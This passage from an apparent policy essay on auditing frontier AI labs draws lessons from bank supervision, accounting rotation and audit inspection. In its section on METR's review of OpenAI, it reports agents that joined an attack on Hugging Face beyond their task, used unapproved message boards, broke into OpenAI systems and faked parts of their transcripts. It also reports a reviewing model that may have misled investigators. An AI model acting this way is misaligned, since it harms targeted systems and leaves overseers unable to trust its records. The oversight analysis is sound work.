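The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams of examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they failed to prevent it. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, feared to speak up within their own organisation, and softened findings while seeking consensus. One interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

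The New York Fed then hired more specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften this conclusion, but she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her seven months after she joined.

*Inside the New York Fed* (Bernstein, 2014), published by ProPublica with the radio programme *This American Life*, drew on about 46 hours of conversations that Segarra had secretly recorded. In one, the New York Fed's senior examiner at Goldman calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The reporters say the examiners then raised the deal with Goldman only mildly.

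The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings cover one disputed case, and Beim's report rests on interviews. But both describe the problem Chiodo fears, in an organisation whose examiners the banks could not remove. The examiners also had legal authority, which Gyges rightly says METR lacks, but it evidently did not prevent the problem.

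Reporting lines may partly explain why the cases of Goldman and Andersen differ from that of nuclear plants. At Goldman, a senior examiner who dealt with the bank day to day had great influence over the team's conclusions. Duncan had a similar position at Andersen when he disregarded the firm's specialists. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant reports to someone who works elsewhere.

Rotating examiners also has drawbacks. In the 2012 London Whale affair, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (2014) found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in that office years earlier but never carried out the examinations they planned. When the New York Fed reorganized its supervision teams in 2011, it lost much of what its staff had known about the office.

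### What returning auditors report in factories

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) offers better evidence on familiarity, because it covers nearly 17,000 audits. Large brands commission these audits to check whether their suppliers' factories employ children, lock fire exits or underpay staff. The study compared how many violations different auditors reported, allowing for differences between the factories and for how often each had been audited.

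Auditors reported fewer violations when a team member had been to the factory before. They reported more when the team had more training and experience, and when it included at least one woman. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit, which fits the evidence on fees. Nobody knows the true number of violations at each factory, so a returning auditor may sometimes have been right to report fewer. But if new auditors tend to find violations that returning ones don't, familiarity is the most likely reason.

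*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that bad inspection results at medical device plants predicted later product recalls, but less reliably when the inspector already knew the plant.

These studies suggest that experience of the work helps, but experience of one site can hurt. An evaluator who has spent a year at each of three labs may therefore be a better choice than one who has spent three years at the lab under audit. Labs may resist this because she would also know their rivals' secrets. A strict confidentiality agreement and a gap of a few months between assignments at rival labs would help, though some specialists would be idle during the gap.

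### Why rotation can make audits worse

Accountants have argued for decades about whether long relationships harm audits. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared American companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with similar companies it had not accused. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's appointment than later, with no sign of an increase after nine years or more.

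That doesn't prove that new auditors miss more fraud. A company planning to fake its accounts may replace a difficult auditor first, in which case the planned fraud is the cause of the short relationship. Compulsory rotation is a fairer test, because the law determines when the auditor leaves.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, with a limit of nine years during the period studied. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new firms spent about 17% more hours on the work than usual while charging about 16% less than the firms they replaced. The quality of reported earnings was still lower in the first three years than later, so the extra hours apparently did not make up for the new firms' lack of knowledge about the company.

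A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), found that auditors became more conservative in their last three-year term. By then they knew the client well, and pleasing it could not get them reappointed. A fixed term that the lab cannot renew might likewise let auditors get to know the lab well without giving them a reason to please it.

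Changing only the partner in charge disrupts an audit much less, because the rest of the team stays. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been fixing errors before a successor could find them. In the United States, *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner arrived but did not make fewer new ones.

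The largest American study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), is less encouraging. It used the PCAOB's confidential data and found no general decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. It suggests that firms work hard to make planned handovers smooth. Unplanned changes were more disruptive.

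Rotation therefore tends to do harm when knowledge of the client builds slowly and leaves with the person. If an evaluator needs eight weeks to learn how a lab runs its models, she has three weeks left to find faults in an 11-week stay and none in a six-week stay. OpenAI's pilots cover narrower questions, so their assessors have less to learn. But a short visit would not work well for checking every route to a lab's strongest model.

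### How long to stay

The table uses invented figures to show an evaluator's average audit quality over stays of different lengths. Her chance of finding a given fault is 40% in her first six months, 60% in the next six, 70% in the six after that, and 80% from then on. Her chance of reporting what she finds starts at 95% and falls by five percentage points every six months as she gets to know people. In the last column, the chance of reporting instead drops to 70% almost at once and stays there, as the "three weeks" remark in Beim's report might suggest.

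| Length of stay | Sympathy grows slowly | Sympathy sets in at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 2 years | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 3 years | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 4 years | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The case for rotating auditors depends on how quickly they come to sympathize with the company, which nobody has measured at a lab. If sympathy grows slowly, any limit from two to four years works about equally well, and a six-month limit would be a serious mistake. If it develops at once, limiting an auditor's stay does no good, because each replacement soon becomes just as sympathetic and knows less than the auditor who left.

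Labs also change faster than banks or nuclear plants. If a lab rebuilds its cluster every year, an evaluator's old knowledge loses value and a newcomer has less to catch up on, which favours the shorter end of the range. Two years, or three at most, seems a reasonable starting term for each evaluator. The evaluation organisation could stay longer, since few others could replace it.

Staggering the replacements matters at least as much as the time limit. A team of six that arrives and leaves together every three years takes all its knowledge with it. If two people leave each year instead, the other four can show the newcomers where the spare copies are. The newcomers can ask why nobody has closed the old administrator account, which the others may no longer think to question. METR could probably find two new people a year for one such team, but would struggle to do so for several labs at once.

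### A reviewer who never enters the building

Auditors' sympathy for the lab's staff does the most damage when they decide how serious a fault is. As with former insiders, the remedy is to have someone else rate the faults, here a reviewer who has no contact with the staff. The reviewer should rate each fault before seeing the audit team's rating, using a description that leaves out the names of the people responsible.

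The reviewer can judge only what the team passes on. A friendly evaluator might never write down that the vice-president's account still works, or might mention it to him first and accept his explanation. Team members should therefore record every suspected fault on the day they notice it, including those they later dismiss, in a log that neither they nor the lab can edit. Using the invented figures, if the team finds 80% of faults and records 90% of those, and the reviewer reports 95% of what she reads, audit quality is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68, which is better than any figure in the table.

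Labs will worry about sending sensitive evidence outside, but they could let the reviewer read it on a locked-down terminal in the auditor's office. If some evidence is too sensitive even for that, she could visit a secure room to read it, without meeting the people whose work she is judging.

Comparing the two sets of ratings over time would also show whether the team's judgement is changing. Suppose that in its first quarter the team rates three of 40 faults less severely than the reviewer does, and a year later it rates 12 of 40 less severely. The faults may have become harder for an outsider to understand, but the board would have good reason to ask whether the team had become too comfortable with the company. It could then bring in new people earlier than usual.

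Agreeing in advance on the claim to be tested also offers some protection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. A claim such as "No executive can switch off the log unnoticed" is harder to reinterpret in the company's favour than a general question about whether security is good, once an auditor has spent a year becoming friendly with the staff.

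### Who the embedded team answers to

A manager at the auditor who does not work at the lab should decide the team's pay, promotion and assignments. The team should send its findings to that manager and the independent board committee at the same time. The letter organized by the AI Evaluator Forum calls for prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards, and one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

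Transluce's agreement partly meets this standard. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. But disagreements about access go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that fails. This order is sensible for routine problems such as a missing password, but an auditor who finds that an executive could use a model in secret should be able to go straight to the committee.

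Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to enter the building, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs some such check to keep out spies. But a company can also benefit from getting rid of a single inconvenient specialist, as Enron's managers did. If a lab rejects or removes an evaluator, it should have to give the board committee its reasons in writing, and the committee should hear from the evaluator too.

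Rules on social contact can be fairly simple. Embedded evaluators should talk to engineers as often as the work requires, in private if the engineers prefer. They should eat in the same canteen but pay for their own lunch, and stay away from staff parties, company trips and the Friday drinks that worry Chiodo. They should also have a private office, because an employee is unlikely to report an executive in an open-plan one.

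Finally, each member of the team needs a way to disagree with its leader. Segarra and Bass both disagreed with colleagues who were closer to the client and had more influence. Letting members send a short written dissent to the outside reviewer and the board committee, without anyone's approval, would take almost no effort.

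## Fixing access and publication rights in the contract

A written dissent is of little use if the lab can keep it confidential. METR takes no fees from the labs it assesses, but it cannot examine a lab without permission. The lab decides which records outside assessors see and whether to invite them back, and it usually has some say over what they publish.

That control can undo the benefit of a good auditor. In the invented figures used earlier, an auditor who is both skilled and independent has an audit quality of 0.76. If the lab removes half of her findings before publication, the quality of the published audit falls to 0.38, the same as the independent generalist's.

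### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked for the analysis and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

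The agreement left out much that an outsider would want to know. Agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. METR lists both as out of scope, along with OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and plans to prevent another attack.

The three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, expected to spend two days on site but spent six. The main records were transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and the messages the agents sent one another.

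| Visit | Records supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts in two batches; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time to study them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
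| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them new, for about 1,300 in all | The records were nearly complete, and agents had faked parts of some transcripts |

After the first visit, METR offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader records and publishing a report that clearly stated what was missing. OpenAI chose the report because collecting everything would have taken much longer. METR then took 15 messages about the attack and could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the team back to see more.

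METR's freedom to write about the gap probably helped to close it. The extra records mattered, too. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked the record of some commands they had run. The investigators learned this only on the third visit and would have missed it in a two-day investigation.

METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had so many long transcripts to read that it left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They had no access to the model behind the other 95%, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

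OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private draft contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR marks in the text.

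OpenAI returned drafts four times in August, with comments that went beyond redaction. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell whether a change of emphasis made the report clearer or only more favorable to OpenAI. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

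METR stands by its conclusions, and the published report is unflattering. It describes about 700 agents joining the attack, many after recognizing that it was outside their task. The narrow scope is a more serious limitation than any softening of tone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's analysis. A customer who read only that could easily assume outsiders had checked the safeguards.

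### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR again accepted free tokens but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR could share its main conclusions freely when it published the results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating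 further. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

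The main evidence left in public was a measure of progress that combines many benchmarks. On that measure, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. But depending on how METR did the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the earlier pace. It was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers who want a firmer answer have to trust METR's reading of documents that the public cannot see, and one member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic.

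Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the details would help rivals move faster, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest led to a given redaction. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

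The right to publish conclusions still let METR tell readers that "roughly two" would have described the speed-up better than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts. METR could make that correction only because it had read Anthropic's private report as well as the public one.

### The option to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a real improvement on some earlier agreements. They could still redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that companies removed some interesting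 supporting details without a note to readers.

Each company could also leave the exercise for any reason before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. METR says it offered this silent exit partly because it needs good working relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

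If a lab can withdraw from an assessment without the report disclosing it, the published results can badly mislead readers. Suppose six labs join an assessment and the auditor finds serious faults at three. If two of those three withdraw, the report covers four labs and shows faults at one, or 25% instead of 50%, and readers can't distinguish the two that left from labs that never took part.

Letting companies leave silently was probably a reasonable concession for a first pilot, since they might have refused to join without it, and METR told readers about the option. It would be a bad term in an audit that a board has promised to customers, because a lab could hire an auditor, see a damaging draft, end the work and start again with someone else.

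METR depends on access, but it has still criticized a lab in public. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report from Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access, which is some evidence, though from a single case, against the fear that one harsh review ends the relationship.

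### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

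According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it does not seek to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

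Anthropic's exception for new firms could matter because the White House accord will bring in auditors who have never worked at a frontier lab, and a new firm has the least power to resist a client. A board that hires a new firm should find out when the lab's sign-off right ends and whether the firm may say publicly that the lab has it.

Giving up a veto does not guarantee that the evidence will be published either. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. Two weeks later, METR published its conclusions without most of its best evidence.

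Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, but the essay gives her own views. Financial auditors do not publish their evidence, but they judge accounts against agreed standards, and inspectors can reopen their files. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so readers have much less basis for judging a conclusion published without its evidence. A claim about access controls falls between these two cases, because anybody can understand what it means for an executive to copy a model without leaving a record.

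### What happens when a company changes its accountants

American law makes it hard for a company to suppress an unwelcome financial audit. The auditor's report must give an opinion on the accounts or state that the auditor cannot give one, for example because the client withheld records. The auditor can resign before reporting, but the resignation must be disclosed.

A listed company whose auditor leaves must announce it within four business days. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether the audit committee approved the change, and any serious disagreement over accounting or the scope of the audit in the previous two years. The departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, which the company must file publicly. Companies need not explain why they dismissed an auditor, so they can still conceal a dispute, but the auditor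 can use the letter to contradict false statements in the announcement.

The company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor, before hiring it, about a disputed accounting question or the opinion it might receive. This rule targets opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give it a more favorable report.

*Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) showed why comparing companies' audit reports before and after they switch auditors can mislead. Earlier studies had made that comparison and found that reports did not generally improve, which seemed to suggest that shopping for a better opinion failed. Suppose a struggling company has a 50% chance of a bad report from its present auditor and a 40% chance from a new one. Switching helps it, but it may well get another bad report, and the comparison then shows no gain.

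Lennox used data on British companies to estimate what report each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. The companies would have received bad reports more often, so they seem to have avoided some bad reports by choosing when to keep or replace their auditors. The result depends on how well a statistical model predicts reports that no auditor wrote, but it fits with Enron's managers getting Bass removed.

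*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) also found signs of opinion shopping in American audits of internal controls, more often where audit firms competed harder for clients. The shortage of AI auditors may therefore limit opinion shopping for now, since a lab has few alternatives. Shopping will become easier as accounting and consulting firms enter the field, and labs have no duty to announce a change of auditor.

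### What a lab may fairly keep secret

Some secrecy protects the public. A report that names an open administrator account shows attackers where to break in, and details of a dangerous test could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also considers information about computing power and training methods commercially sensitive. Employees who speak to an auditor about an executive may need protection, so the auditor should be able to withhold their names from the lab.

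Auditors can also leak secrets without meaning to. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key and used public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses. A small nonprofit that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target, so a lab can reasonably insist that the most sensitive records stay on its premises and that the auditor's security pass an outside test.

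The two measures that Reuters described need limits. A lab can log which files an evaluator opens, but a lab employee who sits in on the evaluator's interviews will keep other employees from speaking freely. A rule against one person working at two labs at once seems fair, but if it applied to a whole organisation, the first lab to sign a contract with METR could deprive every other lab of METR's services.

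An audit of access controls should need far fewer redactions than METR's study of research speed, because rivals learn little about training a better model from knowing how many people can copy an existing one. If a lab cuts most of an access-control report on the grounds that it would help rivals, the board should be suspicious.

### Clauses to look for

The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer.

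| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor chooses which systems, records, staff and dates to examine in testing the agreed claims. The company gives written reasons for any refusal, and the auditor may publish the fact of the refusal. |
| Redaction | The company may remove only details that would help an attacker or weapon-maker, trade secrets, personal data, and information that the law forbids it to publish. It may not remove a conclusion or a severity rating. |
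| Notice | The public report marks each redaction that the auditor considers material, names the ground for it, and explains how far the conclusions depend on the missing material. |
| Comments | The company sends comments in writing. The auditor decides what to change, and gives the board committee both the comments and the earlier draft. |
| Disputes | An arbiter named before the work begins rules on disputed redactions within ten working days. The auditor may publish everything else in the meantime. |
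| Full report | The auditor sends the unredacted report to the independent board committee, and to any regulator with authority over the subject, when she sends it to the executives. |
| Termination | If the audit ends early, the company announces this within four business days and discloses any disagreement. The auditor may publish a reply. |

Under the scope clause, the board and the auditor first agree on the claims to be tested, such as "No executive can switch off the log unnoticed". The auditor then decides what she needs to see to test them, and she may use her access only for that purpose. If OpenAI's agreement with METR had worked this way, METR could have examined events after 13 July that were relevant to its questions.

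The notice clause should also cover evidence that the lab never put in its own report. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, it saw the unredacted version and published a synopsis of the redactions. The February report that METR criticized had no specific redactions to comment on. It relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarized, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. A lab could avoid a strict redaction clause by summarizing evidence in this way instead of redacting it.

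Suppose the auditor finds the forgotten administrator account. Her full report names the account, the machine it was on and the vice-president who could use it, and lists the commands the auditor ran to copy a test file. The public version could read: "One account allowed an executive to copy the company's strongest model without leaving a record. We rate this fault as severe. We have withheld the account's location for security reasons." This tells customers what the fault allowed and how serious it was, while giving attackers little they could use.

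If the account is still open, even the short version might lead someone to look for it. In that case, the auditor could delay the finding for a fixed period while the lab repairs the fault. Security researchers commonly allow software companies 90 days, but closing an account should take hours, so a week would usually be enough. The delay should end on the set date even if the lab hasn't finished, because otherwise the lab could keep the finding secret by never fixing the fault.

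The arbiter must have no ties to either side and enough technical knowledge to judge a claim that information must stay secret. A retired judge advised by a security engineer could do the job, under the same confidentiality terms as the auditor. The contract should name the arbiter in advance, because once a dispute begins, the lab gains from any delay in choosing one.

A lab with a strong bargaining position may refuse some of these terms. The board should hold out longest for receiving the full report. Directors are already entitled to know the company's secrets, and sending them the report reveals nothing to rivals or attackers, so trade secrecy isn't a plausible reason for an executive to object.

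## Overseeing the auditors

A strict contract ensures that the board receives the auditor's full report, but the board still cannot tell whether she did the work behind it. If she never searched for old administrator accounts, her clean report reads the same as one from an auditor who searched everywhere and found none. Somebody has to check the auditor, and governments and professions have four main tools for doing so.

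| Tool | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Keeps unqualified or conflicted auditors out of the market | A real test of competence, and enough auditors that the licensing body can afford to turn one away |
| Inspection | Reopens finished audits to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Files the auditor must keep, skilled inspectors, written standards, and money that auditors cannot withdraw |
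| Liability | Lets people who relied on a bad audit sue | A fault that comes to light, a provable loss, and an auditor or insurer able to pay |
| Penalties | Fines, suspends or bars the auditor | Proof of misconduct, and a punishment the authority is willing to use |

Liability and penalties raise what an auditor loses if her silence comes to light. Inspection raises the chance that it does, which is otherwise low in an audit of access controls. In the earlier invented example, reporting the account costs the auditor's firm an expected $6 million, exposure would cost it $30 million, and secret use of a model may come to light only 2% of the time. Suppose an inspector reopens three of six labs' audits each year, chosen at random, and notices an omitted fault half the time. The chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.75, or about 27%, and silence now costs an expected $8 million. If the inspector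 reopens all six, the chance is 51%, and reporting is cheaper than silence if exposure would cost the firm $12 million in total. Without inspection, that total would have to exceed $300 million.

The PCAOB could never reopen every audit of a public company, because there are thousands. An overseer with six labs to cover could.

Liability looks less promising. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer and given it 32 copies of the certificate to show to others. New York's highest court held that a lender who relied on the certificate could sue the accountants for fraud but not for carelessness. Many states have since relaxed that rule, but a customer who relies on an AI audit that somebody else commissioned could face the same obstacle. The audit contract can remove that obstacle by naming the groups entitled to rely on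 the report, though the auditor will probably charge more.

### When audit firms chose their own reviewers

Before 2002, American accountants oversaw one another through peer review. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies picked a reviewer, usually another audit firm, to examine its methods and a sample of its work. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were significantly more likely to switch reviewers after an unfavourable report. In December 2001, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. The profession also had a supervisory body, the Public Oversight Board, but the accountants' institute withdrew the board's funding after a dispute over how much authority the board had.

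Peer review did have one advantage over the PCAOB inspections that replaced it. Earlier research had found that firms with clean peer reviews gained clients and firms with bad ones lost them, but Lennox and Pittman found no such response to the PCAOB's early reports. They attribute the difference to information missing from those reports. A peer reviewer gave the firm an overall verdict and described weaknesses in its quality controls. The PCAOB gives no overall verdict, and by law it cannot publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

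A published verdict on each AI auditor would help boards choose among them, and an overseer could supply one at little extra cost. Some clients may not want a tougher auditor, but inspection can improve audits even if clients ignore the results.

Critics of the PCAOB also raised a second objection, that the new system may have gained independence at the expense of skill, because its inspectors had left their firms while peer reviewers were practising auditors with up-to-date knowledge. The inspectors averaged 12 years of experience in public practice, which partly answers this. The objection applies even more to AI, because nobody has 12 years of experience auditing frontier AI companies, and an inspectorate would recruit from the same small group as the auditors and the labs.

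### What changed when inspectors could visit

The best evidence on inspection comes from foreign auditors. The PCAOB must inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC, including those abroad, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having adjusted their profits.

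Governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so something else may have changed in the countries that refused. Auditors may also have issued some of the extra warnings to protect themselves. Still, this comparison avoids the main problem with studying American firms, which all came under inspection just as the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. It also measures the effect of the threat of inspection, since auditors knew that inspectors could come. The difference appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator, so a second overseer may be worth having.

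Inspection can also drive bad auditors away. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). They had worse records than the firms that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor. The paper concludes that inspections raised quality by giving weak auditors a reason to leave. Other parts of the Act took effect at the same time and may have contributed. The new auditors may also have issued more warnings because they were warier of unfamiliar clients.

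AI assurance could not easily absorb losses like that, because only five or six organisations are able to test a frontier model. If two of them quit because a strict new inspectorate made the work seem not worth the trouble, labs might have no one to hire. An AI inspectorate would probably have to spend its first years helping weak auditors improve.

The study most relevant to audits of access controls is *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), by the same two researchers. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported fewer problems with clients' financial controls, while more companies whose accounts proved wrong had received clean opinions on those controls. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at this work. Audit firms whose control audits did badly under inspection then gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated.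 They also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work. So inspection can improve the checking of controls, but it helped that the inspectors were looking for that particular weakness.

### The PCAOB since 2025

An overseer also has to survive political opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision, as Kramer recounts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. By July 2026, after the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, a large law firm was advising that audit firms had never had a better time to challenge inspection findings successfully.

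The SEC itself has also become less active. It publicly opened no enforcement actions against audit firms in 2025, down from seven in 2024 and 17 in 2023, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*.

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB by funding it through a levy and letting the SEC remove board members only for serious cause. The levy still prevents any audit firm from cutting off the money, although the SEC approves the budget. But in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on removals, and the SEC has since replaced most or all of the board under three successive administrations.

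The PCAOB's design protected it much better against auditors than against politicians. It still inspects firms and publishes the results, and elected governments are entitled to change how strictly a regulator works. But a government that wanted a lab's help, or secret use of its models, could weaken an AI overseer in the same way without repealing any law. This is a good reason to have more than one overseer, answerable to different governments.

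### Too few firms to punish

In August 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors had charged Andersen three years earlier, and the charge had helped destroy it. This time the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. KPMG kept to the terms, and a judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

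Andersen's collapse had left four large audit firms. If KPMG had closed too, a company that used KPMG as its auditor and bought certain consulting services from another of the four would have had two firms left to choose from, because an auditor may not sell those services to its client. KPMG's offence concerned tax advice, not audits, but closing the firm would have been just as hard after a string of bad audits.

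Regulators are less lenient with small audit firms. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, over audit failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but other firms were available to take them.

AI evaluators have few staff but, like KPMG, would be hard to replace. If METR were at risk of losing its licence, four labs and several governments would have reason to ask the overseer to spare it. An overseer therefore needs milder penalties that it would be willing to impose, such as making the auditor repeat the work at its own expense, publishing what the auditor missed, or barring an individual from leading audits for two years.

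Punishing individuals avoids closing the firm but is also difficult. Prosecutors charged more than a dozen people over KPMG's tax shelters, and the courts threw out the cases against 13 of them because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. This is another reason to put more effort into inspection, since modest penalties can deter misconduct when it is likely to be discovered.

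### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 reports already cover staff permissions and logs, but they are a cautionary example because the client makes most of the choices and hardly anyone checks the result.

The client picks the auditor and describes the system that the report will cover. The report must cover security, but the client can choose whether to add confidentiality, privacy and two other subjects. The client can ask for a Type 1 report, which examines the design of controls on a single date, or a Type 2 report, which tests whether they worked over a period of months. A lab could include the service it sells to customers and leave out the research cluster that holds its strongest model. The report could then be accurate without covering the old administrator account. A careful reader could notice the omission in the description of the system, but many customers only ask whether a supplier has a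 SOC 2 report.

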